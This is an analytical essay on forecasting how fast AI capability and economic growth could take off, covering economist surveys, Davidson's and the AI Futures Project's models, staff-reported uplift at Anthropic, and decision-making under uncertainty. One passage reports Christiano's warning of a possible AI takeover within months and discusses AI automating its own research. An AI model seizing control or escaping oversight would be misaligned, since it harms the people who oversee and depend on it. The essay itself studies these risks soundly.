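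The argument is that labour has always held growth back. A factory that doubles its machines but not its workers makes less than twice as much. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output, and an economy can grow as fast as it can build more of them. In the simplest version, output is A × K, where K is the value of all the machines and A is what a dollar of machines produces in a year. If a share s of output goes into new machines and a share δ of the old ones wears out each year, then:

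growth = s × A − δ

Suppose that s is 20% and δ is 5%. Growth is then 15% if a dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, and 3% if it produces 40 cents. Full automation is therefore compatible with either side's forecast, depending on how much output a dollar of machines produces. People who expect explosive growth add that AI would also do research, which would keep raising A, so growth would accelerate.

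The economists' written explanations are mostly about why AI's economic effects would be slow or small. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), describes the main themes. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Power plants, data centres and automated factories take years to build. Ageing populations, trade wars and political instability might cancel some of the gains, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Some economists added that very capable AI could cause unrest, or lead so many people to stop working that output suffered.

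Respondents in the top fifth for expected growth thought scientific breakthroughs would outweigh all of this. A few doubted that US output would still be a meaningful measure, for instance if much of the economy moved into space.

The diffusion argument is strong for 2025–29, since AI that arrives in 2030 can't do much for growth before then, but it is weaker for the late 2040s. By then firms would have had more than fifteen years to adopt AI that surpassed people in 2030, and the AI would presumably have kept improving, yet the economists' median rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. Slow adoption alone does not easily explain such a small rise. The economists must also be counting on lasting bottlenecks, or on AI being less useful than its description suggests.

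Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have stayed close to past growth rates because the survey page displayed them so prominently. They note that the rapid scenario may fall short of what the most bullish people in the industry expect.

The case for explosive growth is also incomplete, because it only shows what could happen if machines replaced nearly all labour and nothing else became scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves list regulation and physical limits as reasons for doubt. A 50% chance seems a fair way to express uncertainty about whether those limits would hold, but neither that figure nor the economists' 3.5% is a measurement.

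### Doubt and disagreement

Linear pooling adds experts' disagreement to their own doubt, and researchers can separate the two. Suppose that one expert expects growth of 2% and another expects 6%, and that each has a standard deviation of 2 points. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, splits exactly in two:

- **Own doubt:** the average of the experts' own variances, (2² + 2²) / 2 = 4.
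- **Disagreement:** the variance of their central forecasts around the shared average of 4%, ((2 − 4)² + (6 − 4)²) / 2 = 4.

The total variance is 8, and half of it comes from disagreement. If each expert were less certain, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the variance from their own uncertainty would rise to 16 and the total to 20. Disagreement would still contribute 4, because the two experts' forecasts are as far apart as before, but its share would fall to a fifth. A small share of disagreement can therefore mean either that experts agree or that none of them is sure.

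Across LEAP's first three waves, forecasters' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between them for 51%. In the economists' growth forecasts, disagreement accounted for less than a fifth of the variance. Much of this gap is probably due to differences in the questions. Forecasters know roughly how fast the US economy has grown, so their central forecasts are similar, while recessions and wars make any growth forecast uncertain with or without AI. LEAP's questions about drug discovery or hard mathematics have no comparable history to base forecasts on.

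Karger and colleagues then split the disagreement again. Part of it comes from economists giving different probabilities to rapid progress, and part from expecting different growth in the same scenario:

| Share of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own doubt | 84% | 80% |
| Disagreement about AI's effects | 16% | 19% |
| Disagreement about the pace of AI | 0.3% | 0.3% |

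Almost all the disagreement is about what AI would do to the economy. This contradicts economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and differ about how good AI will become.

The result needs careful reading, because the last row depends on how much growth people expect AI to add. Disagreement about pace contributes:

(extra growth expected under rapid progress)² × (variance of the probabilities given to rapid progress)

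For 2025–29, the published shares imply that the economists expect rapid progress to add about 1 point to growth, and that their probabilities of rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Disagreement about pace therefore contributes 1² × 0.08² = 0.0064, or 0.3% of the total variance of 2.2. If the economists agreed that rapid progress would add 10 points, the same spread of probabilities would contribute 0.64, nearly twice what disagreement about effects contributes now. Disagreement about pace contributes little here because these economists think pace has little effect on growth. Cunningham could still be right about people who expect capable AI to transform the economy.

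Two features of the method also affect the split. First, Karger and colleagues capped the pooled growth distributions at 10% to stop a few extreme answers from dominating, so someone who expected 30% growth counted as expecting 10%. The cap hides part of the dispute over explosive growth and so probably understates disagreement about effects. Second, two people who both imagined "rapid progress" may have had different AI in mind, for example with or without good robots. This would overstate disagreement about effects, because a disagreement about capability would be counted as an economic one. Karger and colleagues think this second effect was small, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, by assuming faster cognitive progress and slower robotics.

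LEAP provides a rough check on the economists' survey, because its panellists answered a shorter version in February 2026. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main study, and still forecast 2.5% growth for 2025–29. The panel's economists were different people, surveyed at a slightly different time, but the comparison is consistent with the main result.

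A forecast of takeoff in capability therefore cannot substitute for a forecast of economic takeoff. These economists expect 2.5% growth even though they put most of their probability on moderate or rapid AI progress, so an official who saw only the growth figure might wrongly conclude that they expect AI to stall. The official would also learn almost nothing from it about whether AI could soon design weapons or take over AI research. Another jump in benchmark scores would do little to change these economists' views on growth.

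Evidence about adoption might help settle the disagreement between economists who expect modest growth and forecasters who expect explosive growth. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with about 10% of American work hours in 2030, and about 24% even in the rapid scenario. Researchers already estimate this share from surveys of workers. Economists expect modest growth mainly because they think firms take decades to absorb a new technology, and that argument would look much weaker if the share passed 24% well before 2030. If AI kept improving but the share stayed near 10%, forecasts of explosive growth would be harder to defend.

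## Takeoff models built on expert judgement

The economists in the study by Karger and colleagues had to forecast growth in one step. Modellers instead break a question that is too hard to answer directly into smaller ones that might be answerable. To estimate how long takeoff will last, they estimate how much better AI has to get, how fast it is improving now, and how much AI itself will speed up that progress. Readers can then see which estimate they disagree with and try another. But data are available for only some of these estimates, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one of the most detailed attempts, describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

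### The returns parameter

Most models of a software-driven takeoff build on an equation from growth economics in which the speed of progress is A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software quality and E is research effort. The returns parameter, r = λ/β, is the ratio of how much extra effort helps (λ) to how quickly ideas get harder to find (β). Once AI does all the research, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below.

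Researchers estimate r using data from the years when people did the work. If software quality and research effort both grew at steady rates, the equation implies that β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. For example, if software quality doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r is 1.5. The historical estimates that Chan and colleagues cite range from 1.2 to 1.9. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) also conclude from empirical evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns.

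Small differences in r matter a great deal. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling of software quality after AI takes over takes four months:

| r | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 years |
| 1.0 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 23 months |
| 1.9 | 9 months |

The historical estimates may also be too high for this purpose, because companies were adding computing power as well as researchers in those years. Suppose r is 1.5 when labour and computing power grow together, and each accounts for half of research effort. If AI then multiplies the labour while computing power stays fixed, the effective r is only 0.75, and the explosion fades. The effective r would stay above 1 only if labour accounted for more than two-thirds of research effort.

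Better AI would also make AI researchers smarter, which has to be converted into an equivalent increase in their number. For this, Tom Davidson assumes that ten times as much effective training compute makes AI researchers' progress four times as fast. When he later checked this against other people's estimates, he got a factor of 2.2. He calls the conversion a big source of uncertainty in his estimate of r.

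### Davidson's models

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated how long takeoff would take by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, but anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million seemed plausible to him.

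There is little evidence for that factor. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees', so if chimpanzees could never learn 20% of human tasks, a fairly small increase in scale might be enough to go from below 20% to 100%. But AI is much better at some tasks than others. It might reach 20% with methods that could not get it close to 100%, much as machines took over most of the work people did in 1700 without being intelligent.

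The speed is how quickly the effective compute in the largest training run grows, through better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending. Davidson's estimate changed as he added detail:

| Version of the model | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| 10,000-fold gap, crossed at about 3.2-fold a year | 8 years |
| With bottlenecks on human investment | 12 years |
| With AI automating part of the work | 5 years |
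| Median when the inputs vary at random | 3 years |

The last median is shorter partly because some random draws make AGI easy to train, which rules out a large gap. Four-fifths of the simulated takeoffs lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson then adjusted the results by eye for sudden jumps and for delays in training and deploying AI, neither of which the model includes. He kept the median at 3 years but widened the range to 0.3 to 20 years.

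All of this depends on how much computing power AGI needs. Davidson's median was 10^36 calculations with 2020 algorithms. He also gave his probabilities for a median 100,000 times smaller:

| Takeoff shorter than | Median of 10^36 | Median of 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

If AGI is easy to train, the gap is probably small, and companies can cross much of it by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. If AGI is hard to train, they will have used up that option before takeoff starts. So in this model, people who expect AGI soon should also expect a faster takeoff.

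These figures describe what AI could readily do. Davidson expected actual use of AI to spread from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks over about ten years, as long as people kept control of it. He thought superintelligence would probably follow AGI in less than a year.

Some of the inputs can now be checked. A retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that Davidson and Ajeya Cotra were nearly right about spending and chip prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at 30% a year when it was 200%. The 30% figure seems to fit Cotra's estimate better than Davidson's, since software doubled about once a year in his report. Even so, replacing that doubling with the tripling implied by 200% growth would cut the simple eight-year estimate to about six years.

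Davidson's later work focuses on software. He and his co-author Houlden assessed whether software improvements alone could sustain an intelligence explosion, relying mainly on how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen. A toy model by Davidson now predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the explosion.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

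The scenario *AI 2027* came with a takeoff forecast of about one year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assumed that a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best engineers, would arrive in March 2027. They then estimated how long people alone would take to get from each milestone to the next with a fixed supply of chips, and how much AI would speed them up:

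| Milestone | Median date | Human-only time to the next | AI speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | – | 2,000 |

(They also gave a 15% chance that the superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, so that the first gap would take no time.)

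If the speed-up rises smoothly from 25 to 250 times over the 19-year gap, those 19 years of human work take three and a half months, close to the forecast. If every speed-up were a fifth as large, the same work would take a year and a half.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. For the larger speed-ups, they relied mostly on AI researchers' answers about hypothetical situations.

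Nobody has evidence about what human researchers could do in 95 years with a fixed supply of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range around that 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The one-year takeoff that people remember is the middle of a distribution that also includes a takeoff lasting most of the century. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

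### The AI Futures Model

That month, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project replaced it with the AI Futures Model. In its three stages, AI takes over coding, acquires research taste (the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them), and then improves itself without human researchers. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, research taste improves more quickly than ideas get harder to find, which is another form of the condition on r. In other simulations, the explosion stalls until companies get more computing power.

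The new model pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the delay came mostly from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff, forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

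In December 2025, Kokotajlo called the model the best available but said he did not trust it much on dates and trusted it even less on takeoff speed.

With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's contributions to chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. His adjustment mostly raised the probability of a takeoff lasting one to three years, because chip factories take time to build.

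*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) corrected another omission by including the need for companies to train a new model before they can benefit from a better algorithm. This lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs. Lifland again shortened the takeoff estimate to allow for hardware.

Brendan Halstead adjusted both the longest and shortest simulated takeoffs. He gave each simulation an equal chance of a two-year, five-year, ten-year or no maximum, so a twelve-year takeoff had a three-in-four chance of being shortened. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, in case research has unavoidable delays that the model misses. These corrections are sensible, but the numbers he chose are also guesses.

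### Extrapolating uplift

The August update also introduced a much simpler way to date the automated coder, based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the modellers assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 now, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The other rows change one input at a time:

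| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Months to reach 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The answer depends much less on the target. Raising the target from 20 to 32, its value in the full model's median case, adds less than four months.

This method estimates when takeoff starts but not how fast it proceeds. Two people could agree on May 2028, yet one could expect superintelligence six months later and the other fifteen years later, depending on their estimates of r and of how much computing power experiments need.

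### Staff surveys and measured speed

The starting uplift and its doubling time come largely from AI companies' staff. According to Lifland and colleagues, Anthropic's surveys showed coding uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. They lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newest model, Mythos, was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further, to 5 months.

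Staff may exaggerate, but this doesn't affect the doubling time if they always overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor. Kokotajlo makes a similar argument. The estimate is more vulnerable to errors in the early figure, because a small error near 1 has a large effect. If the true uplift at the first survey was 1.5 instead of 1.25, uplift minus 1 grew only sixfold, and the doubling time is more than a third longer.

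METR's trials give reason to doubt how well people judge their own uplift. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on tasks that experienced open-source developers were doing in their own projects. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them about 20% of their time. Their perceived speed with AI was therefore about one and a half times their measured speed.

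AI tools have improved a lot since then, and the follow-up found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expected the most help were less willing to take part. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that many developers would no longer work without AI, even for an experiment, and that METR could not measure the uplift reliably with that design.

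The remaining option is to use surveys, which METR (2026) called flawed but useful in a May report on its own survey. METR asked separately about increases in speed and in the value of people's work. These can differ: a researcher who uses AI to make twice as many charts adds little value if nobody needs the extra ones. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and people's poor calibration on such surveys.

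By October 2026, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

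Even taken at face value, the figure would not clearly support a fast takeoff. The AI Futures modellers estimate that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If staff really were 12 times as productive, each doubling of productivity would have sped up progress by only about 16%, which suggests severe bottlenecks. If they were three times as productive, each doubling would have sped it up by about 40%. Higher uplift brings the start of takeoff closer, but for a given speed-up in overall progress, it also implies that extra labour helps less.

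Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 has a different weakness, which is that Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. It also measures a share of tasks rather than speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work overall would go 1.35 times as fast. A bigger speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74%.

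Insiders have the best evidence but also a stake in the answer. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR studied it, and investors might pay more for a company whose product improves itself. But a company can also have reasons to play down acceleration, which may trigger safety commitments. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR takes no payment for its work but depends on the companies for access, so critics have questioned how far it can check them.

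### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic abruptly changed the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Before METR's assessment, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher was about 2030, according to Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

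The 1.7 estimate starts from METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the extra 0.9 gives an AI speedup of about 1.7. Bot Mutiny reports that the benchmark figure varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the low end of METR's overall range, the same calculation would give only 1.24, which would have surprised few people. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

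Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive of the three sets. This is a reason to trust the model less. Someone who had given equal weight to the model and to a rival that put the chance at 20% would, after this result, cut the model's weight from 50% to 17%.

The modellers dealt with the miss partly by keeping only the simulations that matched the new figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This is reasonable if only the model's inputs were wrong, but if its structure is wrong, the few remaining simulations may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations of the failure but could not reach strong conclusions.

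They also ran several simpler calculations of when a superhuman researcher would arrive, a milestone that comes well into a takeoff that starts with an automated coder, but before superintelligence. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's automation figures gave late 2027, and extending staff-reported uplift gave mid-2028.

### Why agreement can mislead

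In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive gave nearly the same answer "independently". The methods use different data, based on the length of tasks AI can do, uplift and revenue respectively. But Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three, and where the data left room for judgement, his general sense of how close AI was could have pushed each answer in the same direction. The modellers acknowledge this possible bias and say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results.

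The cost of shared error is easy to calculate. If n estimates are equally good and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, they contain as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three methods with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1.15 independent methods. Adding two more equally correlated methods would raise that only to 1.19.

Forecasters also defer to one another. Kokotajlo's reading of the survey data suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but he chose 5 partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt's view that it was longer. Deferring to people with good judgement probably improves his own forecast, but it means that averaging the published forecasts gives too little weight to his reading of the data. If his colleagues' figure were 6.4 months, for example, his 5 would be halfway between their figure and his original 3.6. Averaging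 5 and 6.4 gives 5.7, in which his own reading counts for only a quarter instead of half.

Davidson's work is not a fully independent check either. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra and Christiano all commented on his 2023 report, and his later check on researcher skill used the AI 2027 team's survey and an estimate by Greenblatt. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the people who fear existential risk from AI "a small world", and notes that Cotra, who works at METR, and Christiano are married.

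Christiano had long argued for a gradual takeoff, so his warning this November of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months carries some weight. It isn't independent confirmation, though, because he, Cotra and the AI Futures modellers were all responding to the same report, and Anthropic had removed most of the report's key evidence. If METR misread that evidence, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

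A better check would be to have people who had not discussed the question choose inputs separately, before seeing any results. Kokotajlo and Lifland did something like this in 2025 when estimating how long the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3.

### Criticisms and replies

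One criticism of the original method, which extrapolates the length of tasks AI can complete, is that its forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the growth curve. The AI 2027 modellers thought this length would grow faster than exponentially, because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of five months, AI reaches every possible length within about four years, whether automated coding requires tasks of a month or a century. In August, Lifland and colleagues listed disagreement over the curve among the method's huge weaknesses and gave more weight to uplift, which depends less on the curve.

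Critics also object to the model's complexity. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, whereas the one in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight and gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research. The simpler model's author admires the larger model's detail but expects extremely powerful AI even without the full automation of coding and superhuman research taste that drive the larger model's faster forecasts. A simpler model doesn't necessarily give later dates, since the AI Futures modellers' own simple calculations in November all pointed to 2027 or 2028.

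In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. They later revised this to 75%. Second Thoughts objected that the average mostly reflected measures such as benchmarks and data centres, and that uplift, the measure most closely related to takeoff, was at only 17% of the predicted level. The *AI 2027* side replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. Revenue is evidence that AI is useful, but it does not show that AI is speeding up research.

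By November, the modellers estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of the change from February may be real, because Anthropic's newest models were much better. But the February estimate measured uplift in software research and the November estimate was based on benchmark scores, so the two are hard to compare.

Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks AI could do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it had not released comparable figures, so his evidence and METR's come mostly from different companies. The two sets of evidence also measure different things. AI could greatly speed up well-defined tasks and still struggle with messy ones.

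ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built that possibility into a variant of the AI Futures Model. It separates the skill of finding methods that still work at a larger scale, which companies can measure, from the skill of judging whether a better score reflects anything useful. If both improve at the rate the AI Futures modellers assume, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything arrives in June 2027. If the second improves one-sixth as fast, it arrives in February 2029. The slower rate is as much a guess as the faster one, and this single guess moves the date by 20 months.

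Even commentators who expect fast progress think the November forecasts may go too far. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline expectation. He also argues that forecasters should have made much of the revision earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their acceleration for months. Forecasters who had discounted those statements as self-interested changed their minds when METR, an outside group, largely agreed with the companies.

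## Planning without an agreed probability

Governments and companies have to plan before forecasters agree. In METR's 2025 pilot study, for instance, the two groups' median estimates of the chance of a threefold acceleration were 8% and 20%, and nobody can yet show which estimate is better. One response is to describe the possibilities separately instead of seeking a single number, and to choose policies that would work tolerably well in most of them.

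The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to advise governments, describes three plausible paths to 2030. Progress could slow down or level off, perhaps for lack of data or energy. It could continue at its current rate, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may adopt measures that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people unprotected. The report describes the disagreement fairly, but a finance minister who reads it cannot tell whether the third path has a 2% or a 50% chance, and would probably want to spend very different amounts in the two cases.

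### The case against using the numbers

Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the minister should not want that number. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past cases, deriving it from a trusted theory, or pointing to a good forecasting record. The first two methods work for asteroid impacts, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to relate them to large ones. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no accepted theory, so they call estimates of it guesses.

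A good forecasting record would not help much either, because extinction is a rare event. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take about a hundred million scored forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

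Their last argument, about legitimacy, is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and a risk estimate that reasonable people can reject is a poor reason. They do not object to forecasts of AI milestones. They favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote about extinction, and only part of their argument applies to takeoff speed. The difficulty of scoring forecasts of rare events mostly doesn't apply. If events of some kind really happen 8% of the time, a forecaster who says 8% will very probably outscore one who says 20% after about 60 independent questions. The lack of comparable cases is a much bigger problem, because there aren't 60 takeoffs to score, and base rates for technological jumps vary from 1% to 50% depending on what one counts. The argument about legitimacy applies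 fully, at least to costly restrictions.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts views of AI by whether people take seriously its potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles to that transformation. Many AI company leaders take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. People who want to protect existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. If clinical trials would delay cures that AI discovers, for example, they would ask how to make trials faster, instead of ignoring the delay or treating it as permanent.

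They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects are felt. This view builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor counted even electricity and the internet as "normal". They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to repeat the test by Kirgis and colleagues regularly to get early warning of it. They mainly recommend resilience, meaning that society should be able to absorb harm from AI even when attempts to make the AI itself safe have failed.

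Much of this programme would be worth doing at any takeoff speed. But reforming a drug regulator takes years, so the programme would achieve much less in an eight-month takeoff than in a ten-year one. Choosing it over emergency measures is therefore partly a bet that takeoff will be slow enough for the programme to work.

### Every policy implies a probability

The standard reply to people who reject these probabilities is that leaving AI development alone is also a policy, and on the usual cost-benefit calculation it is right only if the risk is low enough. Defenders of pooling answered Keith's objection to averaging in the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan are open to this reply because they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader commented under their essay that uncertainty counts against both sides, and asked how they could be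 confident in this claim if nobody can estimate the risk.

The reply is correct, but a choice reveals a range of probabilities only if we know how bad the person thinks each outcome would be, and it doesn't make anyone's estimate of 8% or 20% more reliable. The choice can also depend on which policy is the default. Kapoor and Narayanan put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and a voter can accept that principle without having any view on takeoff.

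Another comment under the essay points out that a forecast usually includes what people will do about the danger. If astronomers expect engineers to deflect an asteroid, they may give it almost no chance of hitting the Earth, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection for that reason. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a fast takeoff similarly needs to know how likely it is if nobody slows AI down and what would change if somebody did, but few surveys include both questions.

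### A worked decision

Planners can often avoid arguing about the exact probability by working out the threshold first. Suppose a government can either wait or start preparing now, and its advisers agree on these losses, in arbitrary units:

| | Slow takeoff | Moderate takeoff | Fast takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| Prepare now | 20 | 15 | 40 | 20 |

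Regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the loss from the best policy for that future. For example, if takeoff is fast and the loss is 100 from waiting but 40 from preparing, a government that waited has a regret of 60. If takeoff is slow, a government that prepared has a regret of 20 because it didn't need to prepare. A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would prepare, and can decide this without assigning probabilities to fast and slow takeoff.

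A planner who prefers to minimise the expected loss does need them. Let p be the chance of a fast takeoff, and suppose everyone gives a moderate one 30%, which leaves 70% − p for a slow one:

Wait: 0.3 × 30 + 100p = 9 + 100p

Prepare: 20 × (0.7 − p) + 0.3 × 15 + 40p = 18.5 + 20p

Preparing is better once p is above 9.5 / 80, or about 12%. At 8%, the expected loss is 17 for waiting and 20.1 for preparing. At 20%, it is 29 for waiting and 22.5 for preparing. Research to settle whether p is 8% or 20% would therefore be worth paying for, because the answer changes the decision. Preparing is better at both 20% and 40%, so a dispute between those values doesn't affect the decision, even if it sounds just as serious.

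The threshold depends on the losses, and people disagree about those as well. If the loss from waiting when takeoff is fast is 200 instead of 100, the threshold falls to about 5%, and the people who say 8% and 20% should both prepare. If the loss is 60, the threshold rises to 24% and both should wait. Advisers might therefore learn more from examining the losses than from another round of forecasts.

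Minimising the largest regret also has problems. The planner would prepare even if a fast takeoff had a one-in-a-million chance, and the decision can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose a proposed subsidy for AI development would gain 60 in a slow takeoff but lose 50 in a moderate one and 150 in a fast one. Its largest regret is 110, so the planner rejects it. But including the subsidy in the comparison increases the regret from both other policies in a slow takeoff, because they miss out on the gain of 60. The largest regret from waiting is still 60, while that from preparing rises from 20 to 80, so the planner switches from preparing to waiting.

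### Robust decision making

Real decisions involve far more than three futures. In the early 2000s Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, at the research organisation RAND, developed a method called robust decision making for cases where people can't agree on probabilities. The method starts with a list of policies, whereas ordinary analysis starts with a forecast and looks for the best policy. Analysts use a computer model to simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, varying every assumption that people dispute. They then look for what the failures have in common, revise the policies to deal with those conditions, and run the simulations again. They consider probability only at the end, when they ask whether the conditions that still cause failure are likely enough to worry about.

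One of the best-known applications is a study of the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. The US Bureau of Reclamation published the study in 2012. David Groves and colleagues at RAND helped test the river system against thousands of combinations of future flow, demand and operating rules up to 2060. The flows were based on historical records, tree rings or climate models, and the analysts did not have to agree on which source was right.

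In the simulations, Lake Mead, the lower basin's main reservoir, tended to fall too low under surprisingly mild conditions. This happened when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year, roughly the twentieth-century average, and flow also averaged less than 13 million over an eight-year drought. The upper basin failed to deliver the water it owed downstream only when the long-term average was below 13.8 million and an eight-year average was below 11.2 million. Planners could then ask how plausible those flows were instead of debating climate models in general.

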